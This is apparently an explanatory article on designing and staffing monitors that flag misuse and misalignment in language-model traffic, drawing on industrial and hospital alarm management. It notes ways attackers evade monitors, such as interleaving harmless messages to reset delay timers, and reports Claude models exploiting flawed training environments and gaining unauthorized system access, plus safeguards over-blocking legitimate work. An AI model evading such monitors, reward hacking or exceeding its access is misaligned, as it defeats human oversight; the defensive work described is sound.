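Logging is worthwhile for more than half of the traffic because the loss assigned to it is so small, although a developer who takes users' privacy seriously would assign a larger one. The threshold for blocking without a check is much higher than the 2.15 calculated earlier because the alternative is now a check that stops most attacks, so the developer gains less by blocking at once.

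The right threshold can also depend on the stakes of a particular conversation. In Elkan's example of card payments, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It loses the whole amount by approving a fraudulent payment and earns 2% by approving a legitimate one. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 4%, but a $100 payment only if it is above about 15%. Similarly, a developer could use a lower threshold for questions about nerve agents than for questions about shoplifting.

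The consequences of errors also differ between users. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the cyber safeguards for Claude Opus 5 let anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code but block the same work on compiled programs, which is more useful for attacks. Vetted security professionals can apply to have blocks lifted. False alarms are especially disruptive for them, and their requests are less likely to be harmful.

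### Adding a second stage

A two-stage monitor runs its more compute-intensive check only on conversations that the first stage flags. In the opening example, the first monitor raises 60 true alarms and 9,999 false ones a day. If a second stage keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, 54 true and about 100 false alarms remain. The share of alarms that are true rises from 0.6% to 35%, and the second stage processes only about 1% of the traffic.

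*Agentic Security* (2026) shows that if the stages make independent mistakes, their detection rates multiply and so do their false alarm rates. Here the overall detection rate is 0.60 × 0.90 = 54%, and the overall false alarm rate is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%.

The second stage can't catch the 40 attacks that the first stage missed, so the first stage's threshold should be low. In the bell curve example, escalating 5% of harmless conversations sends 64% of attacks to the second stage, which catches 58% of all attacks. The final false alarm rate is 0.05%, at which a probe alone would detect only 10% of attacks.

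The cost of the second stage depends on how much text it reads and writes. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calculates a language model monitor's cost from the number and price of its input and output tokens. It compares monitors by their cost per conversation and their detection rate at a fixed false alarm budget. For a conversation of 20 messages with 100 tokens each, a monitor that reads it once processes 2,000 tokens, while one that rereads everything after each message processes 21,000. Asking the monitor to reason before it answers can multiply its output by 10 to 100.

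Costs were similarly uneven in a three-stage system for detecting network attacks, described in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026). In a two-day test, detectors reduced 422,509 events a day to 4,732 signals. The system combined these into 85 alerts for a language model, about one for every 5,000 events. The detectors cost $0.0001 a day and the language model cost $0.07 or $0.76, depending on the model. Another 21 rare and severe signals skipped the language model, much like the conversations in the table that are blocked without a check. Human analysts received 42 to 47 alerts a day, of which two or three were false.

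### When both stages make the same mistakes

The benefit of a second stage shrinks quickly if that stage tends to repeat the first stage's mistakes. *Agentic Security* represents this overlap by a number ρ between 0 and 1. In a simple version of the model, the second stage repeats the first stage's verdict on a share ρ of the conversations it receives and classifies the rest independently.

| Overlap ρ | True alarms left | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are real |
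|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 100 | 35% |
| 0.1 | 55 | 1,090 | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 57 | 5,049 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 60 | 9,999 | 0.6% |

An overlap of only 10% leaves about eleven times as many false alarms. According to the paper, two prompts to the same language model are likely to overlap heavily, so the second may add little except delay.

A probe and a separate language model make a better pair than two language models. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores a probe and a small language model gave to jailbreak attempts were less correlated than those of two language models. Averaging the scores of the probe and the small language model also stopped more attacks than combining the two language models, which takes more compute.

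These comparisons used jailbreak attempts, so they are mainly evidence about whether a probe and a language model miss the same attacks. The two could still raise false alarms on the same harmless chemistry questions. A developer can check this by running both on a random sample of harmless traffic and counting the conversations that both flag.

### Results for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on their probe's score. Prompts scoring below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. The best combination sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything. Its weighted error was lower than with the probe alone (2.64%) or Flash alone (2.04%).

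The saving is large, but the exact figures are uncertain. The paper also reports that about 3% of prompts are sent to Flash, which alone would cost more than a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt, unless those prompts were shorter than average. The error bars of most combinations overlap. The test prompts included far more attacks than real traffic does, so the share sent to Flash could be quite different in use.

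Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger and more expensive model than Flash, gave worse results in the second stage at every level of spending, even though the researchers did not count the cost of its reasoning.

McKenzie and colleagues also found that combining a probe with a language model worked better than using either alone. They sent the cases the probe was least certain about to the language model and averaged the two predictions. However, they defined uncertainty as closeness to the median score. Their test data had equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, so the median was probably near the boundary between them. In traffic with one attack in 10,000, the median conversation is clearly harmless, so the same rule would send the language model ordinary chats that don't need a second check.

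A developer with a fixed computing budget can use exactly that budget by choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds. Kramár and colleagues caution against this for misuse monitoring, because an attacker can keep resending a prompt until the random choice lets it through. The combination with the lowest error needs no randomness.

### Results for Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. The oldest has separate classifiers for the user's prompt and the model's answer. The second has a single classifier that reads both together. The third puts a smaller language model in front of that classifier, and the fourth replaces the smaller model with a probe. The researchers counted a vulnerability as high-risk if one attack obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

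| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in compute. In the third system, the small language model processed all traffic and used about 77% of the compute. A probe uses almost none, so replacing the small model with a probe leaves 23% of 27.8, or 6.4. The probe also escalates 5.5% of traffic instead of about 10%, which reduces the figure to 3.5.

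The refusal rate rose at this last step from 0.036% to 0.050%, or by about 140 refusals per million exchanges. Most of the drop from the 0.38% rate of Anthropic's first classifiers came before the probe, since the oldest system in the table already refused only 0.073%.

The evidence that the probe made the system more secure is weak. At the third system's rate, testers would have expected to find 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in their attempts on the last system, so finding only one could easily be luck. The two systems also protected different versions of Claude. The results do suggest that the large saving did not make the system much easier to break.

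The system bases refusals on a combined score that weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45, so it refuses a conversation with a slightly elevated probe score only if the classifier score is high.

### Training a probe for low false alarm rates

A better first stage would help any of these systems. Developers usually train the probe to separate all harmful examples from all harmless ones, but the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate depends only on the harmless examples with the highest scores. They can instead train the probe to maximise the partial AUC, which is the area under the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate over a limited range of false alarm rates, such as 0 to 10%.

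Gao tried this on the LASR refusal benchmark. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but with a threshold calibrated for at most 10% false alarms, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the measured false alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer who chose between the probes by AUROC would have picked the worse one for use under that false alarm limit.

A version meant for a 5% false alarm rate lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%, possibly because a narrower range leaves fewer harmless examples to learn from. Gao had seen the test results before running these experiments and treats them as exploratory. Training for the low end of the range is therefore worth trying, but the developer should compare the result with an ordinary probe on fresh data at the intended false alarm rate.

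### Estimating how many attacks the monitor misses

All of these choices depend on the detection rate, which is much harder to measure in real use than the false alarm rate. Reviewers see the alarms, but a missed attack looks like any other conversation. The direct solution is to have people read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

Reviewing random conversations is a very inefficient way to estimate missed attacks when attacks are rare. If reviewers find no harm in n random conversations, the 95% upper limit on the share that are harmful is about 3/n. For 3,000 conversations, the limit is 0.1%, which still allows 1,000 missed attacks in a million conversations. If the monitor detected 60 attacks over the same period, its detection rate could be as low as 6%.

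In the opening example, the monitor misses 40 attacks among about 990,000 unflagged conversations. Reviewers would have to read an average of about 25,000 of these conversations to find one attack. A sample of 3,000 has only an 11% chance of including any, so the developer should expect a sample with no attacks whether the monitor misses 40 or none.

As with the labels for updating a threshold, reviewers find more attacks if they concentrate on high scores, in this case those just below the threshold. In the bell curve example with a 1% budget, the monitor misses 63 attacks. About 39 of them fall in the score range just below the threshold that contains the next 9% of harmless traffic, where attacks are about seven times as common as in unflagged traffic overall. Reviewers can estimate the total number of missed attacks by counting each one they find as 1 divided by its probability of being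 selected for review.

Reviewers still need to read a random sample of the rest of the traffic. If a new jailbreak gives an attack an ordinary score, reading more traffic near the threshold will never reveal it.

A second monitor can find attacks the first one missed if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the first monitor catches 60 attacks and the second catches 50 on the same traffic, including 30 that the first also caught. The second monitor has caught half of the first one's attacks, so if their detections are independent, it has probably caught about half of all attacks, and the total is about 100. If both monitors miss the same attacks, the true total is higher, so an estimate from a probe and a language model is best treated as a minimum.

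## Alarm load and the people who review alarms

The calculations so far assume that reviewers judge every flagged conversation correctly. Reviewers make more mistakes when they get more alarms than they can handle. Process engineers at refineries and chemical plants learned this decades before anyone monitored a language model. They have since agreed on how many alarms one person can answer and developed ways to remove the rest.

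### The explosion at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The investigation report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists several causes. A control valve was shut although the control system showed it as open. The screens gave the operators no overview of the process. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down, and too many alarms made the operators' response less effective.

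HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* reports that alarms had been arriving in large numbers for five hours before the explosion. *An Overview of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) reports that two operators received 275 different alarms in the last 10.7 minutes. That is one every 2.3 seconds, too fast for the operators to read them, let alone act on them. With fewer alarms, the operators might have had time to discover that the valve was shut.

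### How many alarms one operator can answer

The usual limits on alarm load come from EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre, brings them together.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
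|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Share of all alarms from the ten most frequent ones | Under 1% | More than 5% |

An alarm flood starts when an operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The target of one alarm in ten minutes, or 144 a day, gives the operator time to assess a problem, act and see the process recover.

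The magazine Chemical Engineering gives 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term. It also notes that such limits are based largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write the documents that contain them, so they are a reasonable starting point rather than measured limits. The table draws on the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 and the third edition of EEMUA 191. The fourth edition of EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems* (2024), appeared later.

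Many plants far exceed these limits. In a survey of 15 plants that Wang and colleagues cite, operators received an average of 2 to 33 alarms in ten minutes during normal operation, and between 72 and 625 at peak times. Wang and colleagues also studied a Chinese power station where one generating unit averaged 119. They blame these high rates partly on how easy it has become to add alarms. When every alarm needed its own hardware, a process unit had about 30 to 50 of them, each carefully justified. Now an engineer can add one with a few clicks. The generating unit at the Chinese station has 1,942 measurements with alarms.

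Developers of activation monitors are tempted to add more probes because each one needs almost no extra computation. Twenty probes, each with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, can together flag up to 2% of harmless conversations.

Even a moderate overload of alarms may make people stop responding. In 1998, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people. According to a briefing note from the oil and gas safety group HPOG, investigators found that the operators had routinely ignored alarms, which arrived 300 to 400 times a day. That rate is two to three times the EEMUA limit.

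### Giving every alarm a response

Engineers first reduce the load by rationalization, which means reviewing each alarm and recording why it exists, how urgent it is and what the operator should do. HSE's principles require every alarm to have a defined response and the operator to have enough time to carry it out. Engineers should remove an alarm if nobody can define a response to it. Rationalization does not delay the remaining alarms, but if it removes the only alarm for a problem, operators will get no alarm when that problem occurs.

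Reviewing every alarm takes a team of specialists a long time, so the IChemE Safety Centre suggests that plants with an acceptable alarm system start with "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. Engineers can then replay the past month's or year's alarms to estimate how much a change would have helped. A developer can replay stored monitor scores to estimate the effect of a change in the same way.

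OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* gives an example of a defined response to alarms about an AI agent. The monitor reviews the agent's reasoning and actions, and can stop a conversation when the agent may have misinterpreted its instructions. OpenAI tells developers to stop all further actions in that conversation, avoid retrying automatically, keep the records, and have the person responsible compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. OpenAI also warns that the monitor can flag legitimate activity.

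The requirement for enough time is harder to meet here because the monitor runs separately from the agent. The agent may delete a file or send sensitive data before anyone sees the alarm, so OpenAI still recommends human approval before consequential actions.

"Unusual activation at layer 20" is a poor alarm to send to a reviewer, because the reviewer cannot tell from it what to do. The developer can log the score instead and send an alarm only when the reviewer has a decision to make, such as whether to suspend an account.

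### Deadbands and delay timers

Many of the alarms in a plant are repeats. When a noisy reading hovers near its limit, the alarm switches on and off repeatedly, which engineers call chattering. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of 75 alarm systems in which chattering produced over 70% of alarms on average.

A deadband prevents this by using a lower limit for clearing the alarm than for raising it. In the notation of *OperAItor* (2026), which describes AI agents that operate a chemical process, the alarm starts when the reading reaches L and ends only when it falls below L − h. Suppose a monitor has a threshold of 0.90, and five turns of a conversation score 0.91, 0.89, 0.92, 0.88 and 0.93. The reviewer gets three alarms without a deadband, but only one if h is 0.10.

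A deadband does not delay an alarm if the limit for raising the alarm stays the same, according to the formula that Adnan, Izadi and Chen derive in *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*. The alarm does take longer to clear, and until it clears, a second attack in the same conversation would not raise a new one.

A delay timer raises an alarm only after n scores in a row exceed the threshold. If each score exceeds it with probability p, independently of the others, the average number of scores until the alarm is

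(1 − pⁿ) / ((1 − p)pⁿ).

In the next table, 5% of harmless scores exceed the threshold. The last two columns show a strong signal, with 80% of harmful scores above the threshold, and a weaker one, with 50%.

| Scores in a row required | Scores until a false alarm | Scores until a real alarm, strong signal | Scores until a real alarm, weaker signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 2 | 420 | 2.8 | 6 |
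| 3 | 8,420 | 4.8 | 14 |
| 4 | 168,420 | 7.2 | 30 |

Requiring three consecutive scores above the threshold, instead of one, makes false alarms about 400 times rarer. It delays a real alarm by three or four scores if the signal is strong and by 12 if it is weaker. False alarms fall by less when the scores come from neighbouring tokens, because those scores are correlated. An attacker can also reset the count by making every third message harmless, whereas a cumulative sum could keep some of the earlier evidence.

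Briefly delaying alarms greatly reduces their number in hospitals, where many last only seconds. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) reports that a 14-second delay cut false alarms in an intensive care unit by 50%, and a 19-second delay cut alarms by 67%. In a trauma unit with 316,688 alarms in a year, a five-second delay would have removed 49% of them.

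A delay timer is better suited to alarms for human review than to alarms that block an answer. A five-second delay hardly matters if a person will take several minutes to respond, but a model that writes 50 tokens a second would send the user 250 tokens during those five seconds.

### Grouping and shelving

One cause often sets off several alarms, so engineers group them and show the operator which came first. They can also suppress a "high" alarm once the "high-high" alarm for the same reading is active, a technique that *Alarm System Management* calls eclipsing. A language model's developer could group alarms by user or by jailbreak. If a jailbreak spreads on a forum and raises 2,000 alarms, reviewers can treat them as one case and read a sample.

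Grouping causes no delay if the reviewer gets the case at its first alarm, but if the system waits an hour to collect related alarms, the first one may reach the reviewer an hour late. A group can also hide an attack that shares the jailbreak's wording but asks for something much more dangerous, so reviewers should read the highest-scoring conversations in each group as well as a random sample.

Shelving lets an operator hide a nuisance alarm temporarily. The IChemE Safety Centre's definition includes a control, such as a time limit, that brings the alarm back. A developer might shelve alarms triggered by a security company during an approved test. Shelving can cause the longest delay of any technique here. If an alarm is shelved for eight hours and a real attack begins at a random moment in that time, reviewers will learn of it four hours late on average. Someone who steals the company's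 login details could work without raising an alarm until the shelving ends. The monitor should keep recording scores while alarms are shelved so that reviewers can check them afterwards.

### Evidence of alarm fatigue

Laboratory experiments have shown that people who hear many false alarms quickly learn to ignore alarms or respond more slowly, according to *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*. The paper also reports that in 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, named alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor in serious incidents involving alarms.

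Most of the field evidence comes from hospitals because their monitors raise so many needless alarms. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* gives a figure of about 820 alarms a day for each adult in intensive care, and cites studies in which over 80% of alarms required no clinical action.

The paediatrician Christopher Bonafide and colleagues used video to measure how nurses in a children's hospital responded to alarms. According to Becker's Hospital Review, they recorded 551 hours of care for 100 children, and only 50 of the 11,745 alarms (0.4%) required action. This is close to the 0.6% of alarms that are real in the opening example. The nurses took a median of 10.4 minutes to respond. PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) cites the result as a reason to address alarm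 fatigue.

HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that response times also rose by 15% with each hour of a nurse's shift. If that increase compounds, response times double in about five hours. The researchers suggested that long-term exposure to false alarms might matter more than short-term exposure.

But some slow responses may reflect sound judgement rather than fatigue. The delays endangered none of the 100 children, and Bonafide told HealthDay that the nurses had been good at predicting which alarms would be important. The sample is too small to settle the question, because the true rate of harm could be as high as 3% even if none of 100 children is harmed.

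Other studies have similar limits. In *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, nurses who estimated that more than 70% of alarms needed no action had an average fatigue score of 35.4, compared with 27.6 for those who estimated less than 30%. The nurses reported both the alarm share and their own fatigue, and tired nurses may remember more false alarms. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before a manual was introduced and 46.9% afterwards. "Ineffective" responses included silencing an alarm without investigating the cause, which may do no harm if the alarm is false.

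There is good evidence that people discount unreliable alarms, but much less evidence on how often this makes them miss a real one. Reviewers of AI conversations may well do worse than nurses at telling real alarms from false ones. A nurse knows the child and can go and look, while a reviewer usually has only the text and may not recognise a new jailbreak.

### Reviewing 10,000 alarms a day

The monitor in the opening example raises about 10,000 alarms a day. If each alarm takes three minutes to review, reviewing them all takes 500 hours a day. If each person can read carefully for six hours per shift, the developer needs 84 reviewers on duty every day, or about 118 employees working five days a week, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave.

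Each reviewer would read 120 conversations per shift, at 20 an hour, and find a real attack less than once a day on average. That rate is well above the industrial maximum of 12 an hour, but the maximum was meant for operators who also run a plant, so it does not apply directly to someone whose whole job is reading alarms. Still, the long runs of false alarms would likely cause fatigue.

A second automated check greatly reduces the number of alarms people must review. With the two-stage monitor from the previous section, 154 alarms a day reach reviewers, and 54 of them are real. Reading all 154 takes less than eight hours.

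If that is not possible, reviewers should start with the highest scores. Suppose five reviewers can read 600 conversations a day. In the bell curve example with a 1% false alarm budget, the day's alarms include 37 attacks. If the reviewers read 600 alarms at random, they would find about two of these attacks, but if they read the 600 with the highest scores, they would find about 11. The developer could then raise the threshold until reviewers can read every alarm, since unread alarms don't protect anyone, though they may still be worth logging.

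The developer also needs more reviewing time than the average load requires, because alarms don't arrive evenly. Suppose one reviewer takes three minutes per alarm on average, and both the arrivals and the reading times vary at random. In the standard queueing model, the average wait before the reviewer opens an alarm is

3 minutes × u / (1 − u),

where u is the share of the reviewer's time that alarms fill. The wait is 12 minutes when u is 80%, but 57 minutes at 95% and almost five hours at 99%. A team that shares one queue does better, but it too falls behind if it has no spare time.

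### Dismissed warnings at Anthropic

Reviewers at Anthropic wrongly dismissed some automated warnings in 2026, as the company acknowledged on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The warnings were about training environments, not users' conversations. A training environment is an automatically scored task that a model practises on. If a flaw in the task lets the model score well by cheating, training can teach the model to cheat.

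Anthropic's automated monitors looked for such flaws, and a person had to decide on each environment they flagged. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than this system could check them. In April it stopped changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

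Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed flagged training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company thinks that shortcomings in its quality control, including these dismissals, may have contributed to incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

The case resembles alarm fatigue, but Anthropic does not say how many warnings each reviewer received or how many were false. Unclear criteria or pressure to keep training on schedule could have had the same effect. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning and expects to make the warnings more precise with help from the people who own the environments. Both changes would help whichever cause was responsible. Process engineers would treat the tighter criteria as part of alarm rationalization,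 since a defined response should also specify when a reviewer may do nothing.

### Complaints about Claude's safeguards

When a monitor blocks requests without human review, false alarms affect users directly. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, users complained that its safeguards blocked ordinary software development, computational biology and cybersecurity teaching materials. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarises a report by The Register, counts over 30 such complaints on Claude Code's GitHub page in April 2026. One user reported that Claude refused prompts in Russian. Others had Anthropic's approval for cybersecurity work, but the safeguards did not recognise it when they used the API.

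Thirty complaints show that false alarms occurred, but not how common they were. Most people who encounter one probably don't report it, and complaints also increase when more people use a product. SC Media attributes the blocks to a classifier that enforces Anthropic's usage policy, but doesn't say whether the classifier monitors text or activations.

Anthropic's main remedy for security professionals is to give them different safeguards. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated in October, offers approved applicants three levels of access with fewer blocks. Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days. Some of the people who complained in April already had approval, so the programme predates those complaints. It doesn't help people whose Russian prompts or biology questions trigger false alarms.

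The programme moves some of the work from the user to a reviewer by requiring human review of automated flags by default. Amazon's Bedrock service does not support this yet, so it can offer the programme only to a limited group of customers. Harmless security work tends to trigger many false alarms, and the alarms that used to interrupt users will pile up in a queue unless Anthropic has enough reviewers to handle them.

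### Testing reviewers with seeded cases

A developer can check whether reviewers still respond to alarms by seeding their queue with conversations it already knows are harmful, presented like any other alarm. These seeded cases test the reviewers, unlike canary prompts, which test the monitor.

If reviewers catch 45 of 50 seeded cases, their estimated catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 78% to 97%. They would have to catch 59 out of 59 to show with 95% confidence that they miss at most 5%. If the monitor detects 60% of attacks and reviewers recognise 80% of those, the whole system detects 48%.

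The share of seeded cases that reviewers catch also helps estimate how many alarms were real. If reviewers confirm 40 attacks in a day and catch 80% of seeded cases, the alarms probably contained about 50 attacks, and reviewers dismissed about ten of them.

The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the seeded cases resemble real alarms. The developer can adapt past confirmed attacks, matching the mix of lengths, topics and scores in real alarms, and should replace them before reviewers learn to recognise them. If all the seeded attacks are blatant, even reviewers who are skimming will catch them. Some seeded cases should be harmless, to identify reviewers who mark everything as an attack. The system also has to remove each seeded case after the verdict so that it does not lead to the suspension of a real account.

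Too many seeded cases would make the test unrealistic. Adding 100 harmful conversations to the 10,000 daily alarms takes only five more hours of reading, but it raises the share of harmful conversations from 0.6% to 1.6%. Reviewers who find attacks more often may pay closer attention. That is good for security, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the seeding continues. With 84 reviewers, each would see only about one seeded case a day, so collecting 50 results for one person would take more than two months of shifts. The team's overall rate would be available much sooner.

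### Figures to track

Seeded cases are most useful alongside a few figures from the ordinary queue.

| Figure | How to measure it | Reason to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per reviewer | Per hour, with the busiest hour shown separately | Reviewers have less time for each alarm, or a backlog is growing |
| Share of alarms that are real | Confirmed attacks divided by alarms reviewed | A sudden change in either direction |
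| Time to response | From the alarm to the reviewer's decision, as a median and for the slowest 5% | Decisions come too late to prevent harm |
| Seeded cases caught | Share of harmful test cases that reviewers recognise | The rate falls, or differs greatly between shifts |

Response time should be measured from when the monitor raises the alarm, so that it includes the time the alarm waits in the queue. A sharp drop in reading time, such as from three minutes to 20 seconds per conversation, may mean that reviewers are dismissing alarms without reading the conversations.

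The share of alarms that reviewers judge real can drop either because the monitor is raising more false alarms or because reviewers are dismissing real ones. If reviewers still catch as many seeded cases as before, the monitor or the traffic has probably changed, and the developer should look for the source of the new alarms. If they catch fewer, raising the threshold may reduce the load, but the developer should also have someone else reread a sample of recent dismissals.

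Managers can review these figures weekly. ISA, the society behind ISA-18.2, specifically asks engineers not to add an alarm for a high alarm rate.
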